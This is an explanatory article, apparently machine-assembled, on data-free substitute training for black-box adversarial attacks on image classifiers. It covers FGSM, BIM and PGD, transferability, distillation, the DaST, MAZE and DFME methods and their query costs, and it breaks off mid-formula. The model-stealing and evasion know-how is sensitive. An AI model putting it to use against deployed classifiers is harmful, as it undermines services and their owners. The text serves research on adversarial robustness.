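# Training a substitute classifier without data by setting a generator against it

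## Attacking a classifier through a copy of it

An image classifier takes a picture and returns either the name of a class or a probability for each class on a fixed list. Companies often sell access to a classifier over the internet but keep its workings private, so customers send images and see only the answers. Data-free substitute training is a way to attack such a classifier, called the target model. The attacker sends it images created by a neural network, the generator, and trains a second classifier, the substitute model, to give the same answers. The attacker then studies the substitute to work out how to alter real images so that the target misclassifies them. "Data-free" means that the attacker has none of the images used to train the target.

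### Adversarial examples

The altered images this process produces are called adversarial examples. The changes are hard to see and a person still recognises the picture easily, but a classifier gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named them in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph that a network called GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They shifted every pixel value by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and the network labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

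The shift was not random. Training a network relies on a loss $J(\theta, x, y)$, a number that grows as the network with weights $\theta$ does worse at assigning image $x$ its correct label $y$. The usual training software computes how $J$ changes with each weight, and it can just as easily compute how $J$ changes with each pixel. That list of slopes is the gradient $\nabla_x J$. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss:

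$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues used a purely linear model to explain why such small changes have such a large effect. The model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the image has $n$ values and the weights have average size $m$, shifting every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the sum by $\varepsilon m n$. The total change therefore grows with $n$, even though no single value changes by more than $\varepsilon$. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so shifting each by 0.01 moves the sum about as far as shifting a single value by 30. The researchers claimed that real networks behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to work on them.

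One step is crude, because the gradient changes as the image moves. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated the step in what later papers call the basic iterative method (BIM):

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x_k + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_k, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, which is smaller than $\varepsilon$, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ clips any pixel that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to that limit. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same loop, usually starting from a random point within the limit. These attacks are untargeted, meaning that any wrong class counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong class, so they replace $y$ with that class and take steps that decrease the loss instead.

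All three algorithms need $\nabla_x J$, and computing it exactly requires the model's weights. An outsider who only sends images to a service does not have those weights.

### Why an example made on one model can fool another

Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an example made on one network also fools another, even when the two have different architectures or were trained on separate sets of images. So an attacker can run FGSM or PGD on their own model and try the results on the target.

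*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* uses its linear argument to explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. The paper moves an image steadily along the FGSM direction and finds errors in long unbroken stretches, rather than in tiny isolated pockets that two models would rarely share. A perturbation only has to point roughly the right way and be large enough, so many perturbations can fool two models at once. Different models also tend to pick the same wrong class, and the paper hypothesizes that this is because networks trained on the same data all come to resemble the same linear classifier. To test this, it takes adversarial examples made on a deep network and shows them to two simpler models. On examples that both it and the deep network misclassified, a linear model (softmax regression) chose the deep network's wrong class 84.6% of the time. A much less linear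 model (a radial basis function network) did so 54.3% of the time. These results fit the hypothesis, though the paper acknowledges that the hypothesis does not explain every shared mistake.

Transfer is also far from guaranteed. In the same work, a network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM examples made on itself, but only 40.9% of those made on a second network trained on adversarial examples to resist them. The hypothesis also depends on both models having learned from the same or similar data. A data-free substitute is trained without such data, so any resemblance to the target must come from the target's outputs.

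### What the attacker has to work with

The attacker can send images to the target and read its replies, which may be soft labels, the full list of class probabilities (cat 0.7, dog 0.2, fox 0.1), or hard labels, only the top class ("cat"). Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *DaST*, studied both settings, while Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, assumed soft labels throughout. The attacker doesn't know the target's weights or architecture in either setting. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, argue that the attacker only needs a substitute with enough capacity and a general idea of what kind of architecture suits the task, such as a convolutional network for recognising objects. The ban on data applies only to training the substitute, so the attacker must still have the particular pictures that the target is meant to misread.

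An attacker can also do without a copy. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of black-box attacks, distinguishes transfer attacks from score-based and decision-based attacks. Score-based attacks query the target repeatedly with variants of one image and use the changing probabilities to shape the perturbation. Decision-based attacks need only hard labels. These methods now require few queries, and SurFree, a decision-based attack in the survey, needs 500 or fewer to produce an adversarial example.

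A substitute requires queries to the target only during training, whereas a direct attack requires them for every image. If training took a million queries and a direct attack took 500 per image, the substitute would save queries only after 2,000 images. A direct attack also lets the attacker see the target's replies along the way and know when the attack has succeeded. An attacker using a substitute finds out only after sending the finished image to the target. A substitute is therefore most useful when there are many images to alter, or when the attacker cannot query the target at the time of the attack.

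The attacker must also choose the training queries. Earlier substitute attacks used part of the target's training set or a stand-in collection of real photographs. A data-free alternative is random noise, which does surprisingly well on easy tasks. Truong and colleagues used random inputs to get a copy with over 84% accuracy on SVHN, a set of house-number digits photographed from the street. On CIFAR-10, a more varied set of small photographs in ten classes, Kariyappa and colleagues found that noise gave a copy with about a tenth of the target's accuracy, roughly what guessing would achieve. This may be because a substitute learns very little about the other classes from queries that nearly all get the same reply. In *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching* (2019), Micaelli and Storkey fed 1,000 images of uniform noise to each of several CIFAR-10 networks, which classified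 most of them as birds or frogs.

### Distillation, and a contest between two networks

The idea of training a generator to find better queries came from research on knowledge distillation rather than on attacks. Knowledge distillation is a technique for shrinking a model, in which a small network, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of a large one, the teacher. Soft labels help because they contain information about how the classes relate as well as the answer. For example, a teacher might give a picture of a cat 0.2 for "dog" and almost nothing for "truck". A substitute attack is distillation of somebody else's model, with the target as teacher and the substitute as student.

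Ordinary distillation runs the teacher's training images through both networks. Owners often cannot share those images because of their privacy, size or commercial value, so in 2019 several groups looked for ways to distill without them. In *Data-Free Learning of Student Networks*, Chen et al. (2019) trained a generator to produce images that drew the strongest response from a fixed teacher. A student distilled on those images reached 92.22% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The generator's objective depends on the teacher but not on what the student still has to learn.

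Micaelli and Storkey trained the generator to produce images that the student classifies differently from the network it is copying. The generator turns a list of 100 random numbers into an image, and both networks classify it. The generator takes one training step to increase the disagreement between their answers, then the student takes ten steps to reduce it. This cycle repeats with new random numbers each time, 80,000 times for CIFAR-10. The extra steps let the student catch up on the current images, which pushes the generator to produce different ones. Fang and colleagues proposed a similar method that year, and Truong and colleagues built their attack on both.

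In symbols, with $T$ for the target, $S$ for the substitute, $G$ for the generator and $z$ for the random numbers:

$$\min_{S}\;\max_{G}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)}\Big[\,\ell\big(T(G(z)),\,S(G(z))\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random draws of $z$, and the disagreement loss $\ell$ measures how far apart two answers are. Micaelli and Storkey used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\ell(t,s)=\sum_i t_i \log(t_i/s_i)$, where $t_i$ and $s_i$ are the probabilities that the target and the substitute give to class $i$. If the target returns (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the substitute returns (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the divergence is about 0.18. It is zero when the two answers match exactly.

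The set-up resembles a generative adversarial network, in which a generator is trained to make convincing fakes while a second network is trained to detect them. Truong and colleagues point out that the generator in such a network learns one fixed distribution of real images, whereas here the most useful images change each time the student improves. The generator here is also not rewarded for realism. In Micaelli and Storkey's runs, the images began as coarse textures and within about a tenth of the training had mostly turned into fine patterns that mean nothing to a person.

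A student with about a tenth as many parameters as its teacher reached 83.69% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without seeing a real image. The teacher scored 94.73%, and the same student architecture trained from scratch on the real data scored 91.04%. On SVHN, the data-free student scored 94.06%, against 95.88% for distillation on the full training set. The student's loss included an extra term comparing the two networks' internal activations, which requires access to the teacher that an attacker lacks. Leaving that term out lowered accuracy by about two percentage points on average.

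Micaelli and Storkey also found that the teacher's labels for the generated images were spread almost evenly over the classes, although no term in the loss encouraged this. They reasoned that a generator trained against the student does best when the teacher's labels are hard to predict, and adding an explicit reward for diversity made the student worse. Zhou and colleagues, who later worked without access to the teacher's gradient, expected the generator to get stuck on a few classes and designed their method to prevent this.

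### The part of the derivative that the attacker cannot see

Black-box access complicates training the generator but not the substitute. To improve the substitute, the attacker needs to know how its disagreement with the target changes with the substitute's weights. The target's output for a given image does not depend on those weights, so the attacker can treat it as a fixed list of numbers and get it with one query.

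Training the generator is harder. The attacker has to know how the disagreement would change if the image changed, and changing the image changes both answers. Write $x=G(z)$, $t=T(x)$ and $s=S(x)$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_x \ell \;=\; \underbrace{J_S(x)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s}}_{\text{through the substitute}} \;+\; \underbrace{J_T(x)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial t}}_{\text{through the target}}$$

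where $J_S(x)$ is the table of slopes showing how each of the substitute's outputs responds to each pixel, and $J_T(x)$ is the same table for the target. Given soft labels, the attacker can compute $\partial\ell/\partial s$ and $\partial\ell/\partial t$ from the two answers, and can get $J_S$ from the substitute itself. Once $\nabla_x\ell$ is known, carrying it back into the generator's weights is routine, since the generator also belongs to the attacker. Only $J_T$ is missing. Micaelli and Storkey had the teacher's weights and could simply compute it.

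Dropping the missing term changes the derivative considerably. Suppose the loss depends only on the difference $s-t$, as it does when $\ell$ adds up the absolute gaps between the outputs. Then $\partial\ell/\partial t = -\,\partial\ell/\partial s$, and the derivative becomes $(J_S - J_T)^{\top}\,\partial\ell/\partial s$. As the substitute gets closer to the target, the two tables of slopes should become similar and largely cancel. The substitute's term alone does not shrink this way. It steers the generator towards images where the substitute's answer is changing fast, whether or not the target's answer is changing too. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless train their generator through the substitute alone, while Kariyappa and colleagues and Truong and colleagues use extra queries to estimate the target's term.

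### An accurate copy, or one whose adversarial examples transfer

People build substitutes either to do the target's job or to help attack it, and papers differ in which purpose they report on. Kariyappa and colleagues focus on the first. They divide the copy's accuracy on real test images by the target's accuracy to get the normalized accuracy, and they list crafting adversarial examples as one of several later uses for a stolen model. Truong and colleagues define the goal as matching the target's answers on the target's own kind of data, so reproducing its errors would count as success, although their headline results are also fractions of the target's accuracy. Zhou and colleagues build the copy to attack the target. Their main measure is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial examples made on the substitute that fool the target. In the untargeted case, they start only from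 images that the target classifies correctly, since an image it already gets wrong needs no attack.

A substitute's high accuracy does not guarantee a high attack success rate. Accuracy depends on which class the substitute ranks first at each test image, while FGSM and PGD use its gradients around that image. Two models can agree on every test image and still have gradients that point in very different directions. The success rate also depends on the attack algorithm and on $\varepsilon$, neither of which affects accuracy.

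Micaelli and Storkey tested how closely a student follows its teacher as an image moves from one class towards another. They took real test images that both networks classified alike, moved each one in steps along the student's gradient towards another class, and recorded the probability each network gave that class at each step. For the data-free student, the average gap between the two probabilities was 0.09 on SVHN and 0.22 on CIFAR-10. For a student distilled on real images, it was 0.64 and 0.68, and for some images the teacher's probability for the new class stayed at zero. Yet on SVHN, the student distilled on real images was more accurate. A generator trained to find disagreement produces many images near the borders between classes, which an adversarial example has to cross, and that may be why the less accurate student was the better guide to the teacher. However, the gaps are not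 success rates for a black-box attack, because the test put no limit on how far an image could move and the data-free student had learned with the help of the teacher's gradients.

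## DaST: disagreement followed through the substitute alone

Zhou and colleagues presented DaST (data-free substitute training) at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2020 as the first way to train a substitute for adversarial attacks without real data. DaST drops the target's half of the generator's derivative. This saves queries but leaves the generator with only the substitute's slopes, which contain very little information about the target early in training.

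### One training step

Each step starts with a list of random numbers $z$ and a random class number $n$. For a task with $N$ classes, the generator has $N$ branches, each a stack of layers that enlarge $z$ towards the size of an image. The attacker feeds $z$ into branch $n$, and a few convolutional layers shared by all the branches turn the result into the final image, $x = G(z,n)$. A generator for handwritten digits has ten branches, and the branch for "3" should eventually make images that the target classifies as "3".

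The attacker sends $x$ to the target, runs it through the substitute and measures the disagreement $d$ between the two answers. With hard labels, $d$ is the cross-entropy, where $y$ is the class that the target named. With soft labels, it is the length of the difference between the two lists of probabilities:

$$d_{\text{hard}} = -\log S_y(x), \qquad d_{\text{soft}} = \lVert T(x) - S(x)\rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \big(T_i(x)-S_i(x)\big)^2}$$

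If the target returns (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the substitute (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the soft-label distance is about 0.37.

The substitute takes one training step to reduce $d$. The generator then takes one step to reduce its own loss, which combines a disagreement term with a label-control loss $L_C$:

$$L_G = e^{-d} + 0.2\,L_C, \qquad L_C = -\log S_n\big(G(z,n)\big)$$

The first term falls as disagreement grows, and the second falls as the substitute assigns a higher probability to class $n$. Micaelli and Storkey trained their student for ten steps per generator step, whereas DaST alternates one for one. Training runs for a set number of iterations or until the substitute's accuracy and attack success rate stop rising.

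### What the missing half changes

Hong, Huang and Chen (2022) point out in *MEGA* that the generator's update treats the target's answer as a constant. Suppose the target gives an image a 0.7 probability of being a cat and the substitute gives it 0.6. A small change to the pixels would lower both numbers by 0.1, leaving the real gap at 0.1. But with the target's answer frozen at 0.7, the calculated gap doubles, so the generator moves toward that change anyway. Another change might raise the target's answer to 0.8 and leave the substitute's at 0.6. That would double the real gap, but the generator's derivative doesn't include the increase.

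This error arises only with soft labels. A tiny change to an image doesn't change its hard label unless the image is exactly on a border between classes. The target's derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, so leaving it out causes no error there. However, the derivative doesn't indicate whether a border is nearby.

### Steering the classes through an untrained copy

The branches and the label-control loss are meant to keep the generator from getting stuck on a few classes. Zhou and colleagues wanted to use the loss $-\log T_n(G(z,n))$, which would reward branch $n$ for images that the target puts in class $n$. Reducing this loss requires the target's gradient, which is unavailable, so they replaced the target with the substitute. They justified this by saying that the substitute's outputs gradually approach the target's during training.

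Early in training, the reasoning is circular. The substitute starts from random weights, so the generator's branch for "3" first learns to make whatever an untrained network happens to classify as "3". The substitute can learn which images the target labels "3" only from examples that the target has given that label, and the generator relies on the substitute to produce them. If the target labels nearly every early image "8", neither network has much to learn from. Each query does return the target's own label, so a few stray 3s could start the process, but the method doesn't guarantee that they will appear.

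Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, also use the copy in place of the target to balance the classes, but only after training it. They first train a generator on unrelated photographs or computer-drawn shapes, then use 50,000 queries to train an initial copy, and finally steer the generator with that copy towards a more even spread of classes. This avoids the worst of the circularity, but the attacker needs starting images.

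The two terms in DaST's generator loss also conflict. Take hard labels, and suppose that branch $n$ has done its job, so the target really does label the image $n$. Then $e^{-d}$ is simply $S_n$, and the loss for that image is

$$L_G = S_n - 0.2\log S_n,$$

which is lowest, at about 0.52, when $S_n = 0.2$. The generator therefore does best with an image that the substitute considers only 20% likely to be in the right class. If the target gives the image some other label, the loss can fall all the way to zero, as the substitute becomes certain of $n$. Such images are good training material, because the substitute is confidently wrong about them. But the loss is lowest when the target's label is *not* $n$, which is an odd way to make the target's labels match the branches.

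### A push that fades as disagreement grows

Zhou and colleagues say that they chose $e^{-d}$ over plain $-d$ to keep training stable. Differentiating it shows what the choice does:

$$\nabla_x e^{-d} = -e^{-d}\,\nabla_x d$$

A loss of $-d$ would push the generator along $\nabla_x d$ at full strength for every image. DaST's loss multiplies this push by $e^{-d}$, which is 1 when the models agree and shrinks towards zero as they diverge. With hard labels, the multiplier equals the probability that the substitute gives to the target's label.

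The cross-entropy $d$ has no upper limit, so with $-d$ as its loss, the generator could keep lowering it by making a few extreme images more extreme. With $e^{-d}$, it gains little by raising $d$ on images where the models already disagree strongly. But the images the substitute gets most wrong then do the least to guide the generator towards similar images. They still train the substitute at full strength, because its own loss is $d$.

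With soft labels, the fading depends on whether the distance is calculated for one image or for a batch. Two lists of probabilities can never be more than $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so for a single image the multiplier stays above 0.24. But the paper's formula uses the Frobenius norm, which applies to a table of numbers, such as the answers for a batch of images. If 100 images each have a distance of 0.37, the distance for the batch is 3.7 and the multiplier drops to about 0.02, so the generator would barely change until the substitute's answers were closer to the target's.

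### What a perfect copy would require

Zhou and colleagues describe the training as a game between generator and substitute, with the target as referee. They argue that the substitute is optimal if and only if it gives the target's answer on every generated image. Then $d = 0$, and the generator's disagreement term stays at $e^0 = 1$, its worst value. They conclude that attacks built on such a substitute would succeed as often as attacks built with full access to the target.

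The conclusion doesn't follow from agreement on generated images alone. The argument assumes that every image the generator makes is a valid input to the target, but it needs something closer to the reverse, that the generator can make every valid input, or at least those near the pictures the attacker wants to alter. If the generator always produced the same grey square, the substitute could reach $d = 0$ by learning a single answer and still be wrong about every real digit, with useless gradients.

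No generator can produce the full range of possible images at once. An image from MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, but a generator that takes 100 random numbers can vary its images in at most 100 independent ways per branch while its weights are fixed. It can reach other images only as its weights change during training, and by then the substitute may have forgotten what it learned from earlier ones. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) addresses this forgetting directly by storing old synthetic images, with the target's answers, for the substitute to relearn. DaST trains the substitute only on each new batch.

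If the substitute's soft labels matched the target's everywhere, their gradients would match too. If only the hard labels matched everywhere, the gradients could still differ, but any altered image that fooled the substitute would also fool the target, because the two models would have the same decision boundaries.

Zhou and colleagues concede that nobody can guarantee equality in limited time, and that without some constraint the synthetic images would probably fill only a small part of the input space, in which case the training "cannot work". Their remedy, the label-control loss, acts on the spread between classes but not on variety within a class, so ten branches that each produced one fixed image could satisfy it completely. The case for DaST therefore rests on experiments.

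### The MNIST result with soft labels

The main experiment used MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The target had four convolutional layers and the substitute had five. Trained on soft labels alone, the substitute classified 97.82% of the test images correctly. (Accuracy was 83.95% with hard labels and only 25.15% on CIFAR-10 with soft labels.)

For comparison, Zhou and colleagues trained a second network with the substitute's architecture on the same 60,000 images used to train the target. They made adversarial examples on both this network and the substitute, using FGSM, BIM, PGD and C&W, and tested them on the target. C&W, an attack by Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest change that will work. The table gives the percentage of examples that succeeded.

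| Attack | Untargeted, trained on real data | Untargeted, DaST | Targeted, trained on real data | Targeted, DaST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 59.72 | 69.76 | 12.10 | 23.93 |
| BIM | 85.70 | 96.36 | 37.83 | 57.22 |
| PGD | 37.93 | 53.99 | 28.95 | 47.57 |
| C&W | 23.34 | 27.35 | 10.32 | 23.80 |

DaST does better in every row, and larger perturbations don't explain its lead. In the untargeted BIM test, the average change to an image had a length of 4.81 for DaST and 4.80 for the other network. Both changes are large, equivalent to shifting every pixel by about 0.17 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Mahmood and Rathbun note that attacks on MNIST generally use larger limits than attacks on other datasets, perhaps because people can still read the digits.

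Two of the figures are uncertain. For the targeted FGSM attack, the paper's main table gives 20.45%, but a second table lists that number under a smaller substitute and gives 23.93% for the one used here. The 23.93% figure also fits the margin stated in the text. For untargeted C&W, the main table gives 27.35% and the second gives 23.80%. If 23.80% is right, DaST has almost no lead on that attack.

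Surprisingly, the DaST substitute, trained without real images, outperformed a network trained on the target's own data. But the two networks also differed in what they learned from. The substitute learned from the target's outputs, whereas the other network learned from the dataset without querying the target. Some of the substitute's advantage may therefore come from copying this particular target, including its mistakes, rather than from the synthetic images. A fairer test would add a third network trained on the real images with the target's soft labels.

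The substitute's architecture had only a small effect on the untargeted BIM rate, which was 94.86% with three convolutional layers, 92.47% with four, and 96.36% with five. The four-layer substitute had the same design as the target and did worst, so the result doesn't depend on guessing the target's architecture.

### Attempts to repeat it

Hong and colleagues ran a fairer test of DaST when they compared it with their own method, MEGA. Their MNIST target had four convolutional layers and their substitutes had three. Untargeted BIM examples succeeded 79.02% of the time when made with a substitute trained on real images and the target's soft labels, but only 27.93% of the time when made with DaST's substitute. DaST's substitute reached 66.11% accuracy, well below the 97.82% that Zhou and colleagues reported.

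Different attack settings can't explain the gap in accuracy, since accuracy doesn't depend on them. They also probably don't explain the low success rate, because the same BIM attack worked well from the substitute trained on real images. DaST doesn't seem to have run out of queries either, since Hong and colleagues report that its accuracy peaked after 5.9 million. But the networks differed from the original ones, and researchers testing a rival method have less reason to tune it carefully. The re-run casts doubt on how reliably DaST reaches its published MNIST figures, but doesn't show that those figures were wrong.

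In the notes that accompany the DaST code, Zhou and colleagues say that performance varies from one machine to another even with every random seed fixed, and that training on CIFAR-10 is unstable for reasons they don't know. Both problems make large differences between runs more plausible. The notes record no correction to the published results. They also describe a setting called beta, which is zero for hard labels and positive for soft ones. This setting suggests that the code may add a soft-label term to the hard-label loss, whereas the paper's formulas replace one with the other. Anyone rebuilding DaST from the paper alone might therefore train with a different loss.

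Hong and colleagues also object to how DaST picks its final model. They say that it saves the substitute at every iteration and keeps the most accurate one, which an attacker without real data could not identify. If so, 97.82% is the best result from a run, and an attacker who stopped at another point might have a much worse copy. The attacker could partly get round this by sending the target some of the pictures they already have and want it to misread, then keeping the saved substitute that agrees with the target most often. This would take extra queries, and a handful of pictures would give only a rough ranking.

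## MAZE and DFME: estimating the target's gradient with extra queries

Fang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Free Adversarial Distillation*, called the teacher's gradient "indispensable" at the start of training, because a student with random weights gives the generator no guidance about which images will be hard. They had the teacher's weights and could compute that gradient directly. Kariyappa and colleagues and Truong and colleagues also used the target's gradient to train the generator, but they didn't have the target's weights. They estimated the gradient by sending the target slightly altered copies of each synthetic image and measuring how its outputs changed.

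The attacks MAZE and DFME (data-free model extraction) both appeared at CVPR in 2021. Each trains its generator to increase the disagreement between target and substitute, taking into account how the target's output changes with the input, whereas DaST treats that output as constant. Estimating the target's gradient takes extra queries, and the estimates are very rough.

### Measuring a slope with two queries

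Let $f(x)=\ell(T(x),S(x))$ be the disagreement on an image $x$. To estimate its gradient, the attacker picks a random direction $u$, a list with one number for each value in the image and a total length of 1, and moves the image a tiny distance $\varepsilon$ along it. For small $\varepsilon$ the disagreement changes almost in a straight line:

$$f(x+\varepsilon u)\approx f(x)+\varepsilon\,u\cdot\nabla f(x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{f(x+\varepsilon u)-f(x)}{\varepsilon}\approx u\cdot\nabla f(x)$$

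Two queries, one for the image and one for the altered copy, therefore give the slope along $u$. This is zeroth-order gradient estimation, which uses only the function's values.

Multiplying the slope by $u$ gives the part of the gradient that lies along $u$. Averaged over all directions, these parts add up to only $1/D$ of the gradient, where $D$ is the number of values in the image. The forward-difference estimator corrects for this by multiplying by $D$, and it averages over $m$ directions:

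$$\hat g(x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} D\,\frac{f(x+\varepsilon u_i)-f(x)}{\varepsilon}\,u_i$$

*Randomized gradient-free methods in convex optimization* (2022) explains that, with this correction, the average over random directions equals the true gradient if the measured slopes are exact.

Suppose an image has only two values and its gradient is (3, 4). The direction (1, 0) has a slope of 3 and gives the estimate 2 × 3 × (1, 0) = (6, 0). The direction (0, 1) gives (0, 8). Both estimates are wrong, but their average is the true gradient, (3, 4). In general, $D$ perpendicular directions recover the whole gradient. That would take 3,073 queries for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values. MAZE instead uses ten random directions, and DFME uses one.

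The estimator approximates the gradient of the whole disagreement, including the part that runs through the substitute, which the attacker could have computed exactly. Estimating both parts together can reduce the noise. *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) gives the variance of a one-direction estimate as $(D-1)\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$, so the error shrinks with the gradient. Late in training, the two parts largely cancel, so the whole gradient is smaller than the target's part alone, and estimating it produces less error.

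### Altering the image and not the generator's weights

The attacker ultimately wants to change the generator's weights, and could apply the estimator to them directly. But Truong and colleagues point out that a generator typically has millions of weights, and the estimate gets worse as the number of dimensions grows. The usual measure of its accuracy is the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. With one random direction among $n$ dimensions, the cosine is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.001 for a million weights and 0.018 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. An attacker would need about 325 directions on a million weights to match the accuracy of one direction on the image.

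Both attacks therefore estimate the gradient at the image and carry it back through the generator at no further cost in queries.

They estimate the gradient just before the generator's last operation, a hyperbolic tangent (tanh) that squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1, because a random nudge to the finished image could push a pixel outside the range that the target accepts. If $a$ is the list of values before the tanh, the attacker queries the target with $\tanh(a)$ and $\tanh(a+\varepsilon u)$, which are both valid images, and estimates the slope with respect to $a$. As a side effect, pixels near the limits barely change. At $a=3$, the pixel value is 0.995 and the slope of the tanh is about 0.01, so the same nudge moves that pixel about a hundredth as far as one in the middle of the range.

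DFME sets the size of each nudge, $\varepsilon$, to 0.001. Spread over 3,072 values, this moves a typical pixel by about 0.00002 at most. An 8-bit image file records steps of 0.008 on the same scale, so rounding would erase almost all of the change. The attack works as described only if the target accepts unrounded pixel values and returns its probabilities to many decimal places. Against a service that takes ordinary image files, the attacker would need a much larger $\varepsilon$, which would make the straight-line approximation less accurate.

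### One direction out of 3,072

A cosine of 0.018 corresponds to an angle of about 89 degrees, so DFME's estimate is almost perpendicular to the gradient it stands for. Flügel, Coquelin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Backpropagation*, give the average cosine for one random direction as $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, which is 0.014 for 3,072 dimensions. (The figure of 0.018 is the root mean square, which is always a little higher than the average.)

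The estimate nevertheless points uphill. For one direction, its product with the true gradient is

$$\hat g\cdot\nabla f = D\,(u\cdot\nabla f)^2,$$

and a square cannot be negative. If $u$ happens to point downhill, the measured slope is negative and multiplying by it turns the direction round. A small enough step along the estimate will therefore increase the disagreement, except in the rare case where $u$ is exactly perpendicular to the gradient.

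However, a short step along the estimate raises the disagreement less than 2% as much as an equally long step along the true gradient would. The estimate is also about 44 times as long as the true gradient on average, according to Flügel and colleagues' formula. When they used single random directions to minimise simple test functions, the method struggled with even the easiest ones once there were many dimensions.

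Two features of DFME reduce the problem. Its generator learns with Adam, an optimizer that rescales its steps, so the excess length matters less. Each update also combines 256 images, each with its own random direction. The random errors partly cancel, while the useful parts add up where different images require similar changes to the generator's weights. The combined update can therefore be much better than expected from the cosine for a single image.

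Using more directions improves the estimate, but slowly. According to *QEBA* (2020), which studies direct attacks on single images, the expected cosine grows with the square root of the number of perpendicular directions. On CIFAR-10, going from one direction to ten would raise it from about 0.018 to 0.057. Larger images need many more directions. For a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph, 100 directions give a cosine of only about 0.02, roughly what one direction gives on CIFAR-10.

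Another way to improve the estimate is to search fewer dimensions. *QEBA* draws its directions from a smaller set chosen to contain more of the gradient, which raises the cosine for the large photograph to about 0.06. In *ZOPGA-KD*, Mukherjee, Pulikunnel and colleagues (2026) draw random numbers on a 4 by 4 grid for each colour channel and enlarge the grid to cover the whole image, so each direction has 48 free numbers instead of 3,072. They switch to an 8 by 8 grid once the target gives the desired class a probability of 0.5. Their method has no generator. It starts each image as smooth noise and adjusts it towards a chosen class using gradients estimated for that image, and the student learns from the finished images afterwards. However, coarse changes cannot produce fine patterns. The generator in Micaelli and Storkey's runs ended up making mostly fine patterns, so a disagreement-seeking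 attack might miss useful images if it searched only coarse changes.

### What one iteration costs

Kariyappa and colleagues use batches of 128 images. For each generator step, every image needs one query for itself and ten for its altered copies. Each of the five substitute steps that follow needs one query per image, so an iteration costs

$$128\times(1\times 11+5)=2{,}048 \text{ queries.}$$

A budget of 30 million queries allows about 14,600 iterations. MAZE also retrains the substitute on stored images from earlier iterations, which requires no new queries.

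DFME uses batches of 256, one direction, and the same schedule of one generator step to five substitute steps. Each iteration uses 256 × (2 + 5) = 1,792 queries, so a budget of 20 million queries allows about 11,200 iterations. Five-sevenths of the queries train the substitute directly. With ten directions, that share would fall to five-sixteenths, and the same budget would allow fewer than half as many iterations.

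Truong and colleagues tested whether better gradient estimates justify the extra queries by counting how many queries DFME needed to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of directions. The last column of the table is the total multiplied by the substitute's share.

| Directions | Share that trains the substitute | Total queries to reach 85% (millions) | Queries that trained the substitute (millions) |
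|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/7 | 10.04 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 5/9 | 10.02 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 5/11 | 16.33 | 7.4 |
| 8 | 5/14 | 13.80 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 5/16 | 20.00 | 6.3 |

Going from one direction to ten doubled the total number of queries. The better gradients may have made the images slightly more useful, since the substitute needed 6.3 million of them instead of 7.2 million, but estimating those gradients took far more queries than this saved. The differences between neighbouring rows probably mean little, since five directions did worse than eight, which is hard to explain except by variation between runs.

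Truong and colleagues suggest that precise gradient estimates are wasted early on, when the substitute is still poor, and that rough estimates let the attacker save queries for when the substitute can provide a stronger signal. By contrast, according to Truong and colleagues, the MAZE paper reports that its attack could not learn CIFAR-10 at all with very few directions, such as one. The two attacks use different losses and optimizers, so the number of directions needed may depend on the rest of the design.

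Even with one direction, the attack needs millions of queries. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* calls such attacks costly and impractical for this reason, and notes that many later methods returned to using the substitute's gradient instead of the target's.

### Measuring disagreement on logits

MAZE trains both networks on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two lists of probabilities. Truong and colleagues used a different loss, and their experiments suggest that the choice of loss matters more than the number of directions.

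A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities with a function called the softmax. If the target's logits are $v_i$ and the substitute's are $w_i$, then

$$T_i=\frac{e^{v_i}}{\sum_j e^{v_j}},\qquad S_i=\frac{e^{w_i}}{\sum_j e^{w_j}},\qquad \ell_1=\sum_i |v_i-w_i|.$$

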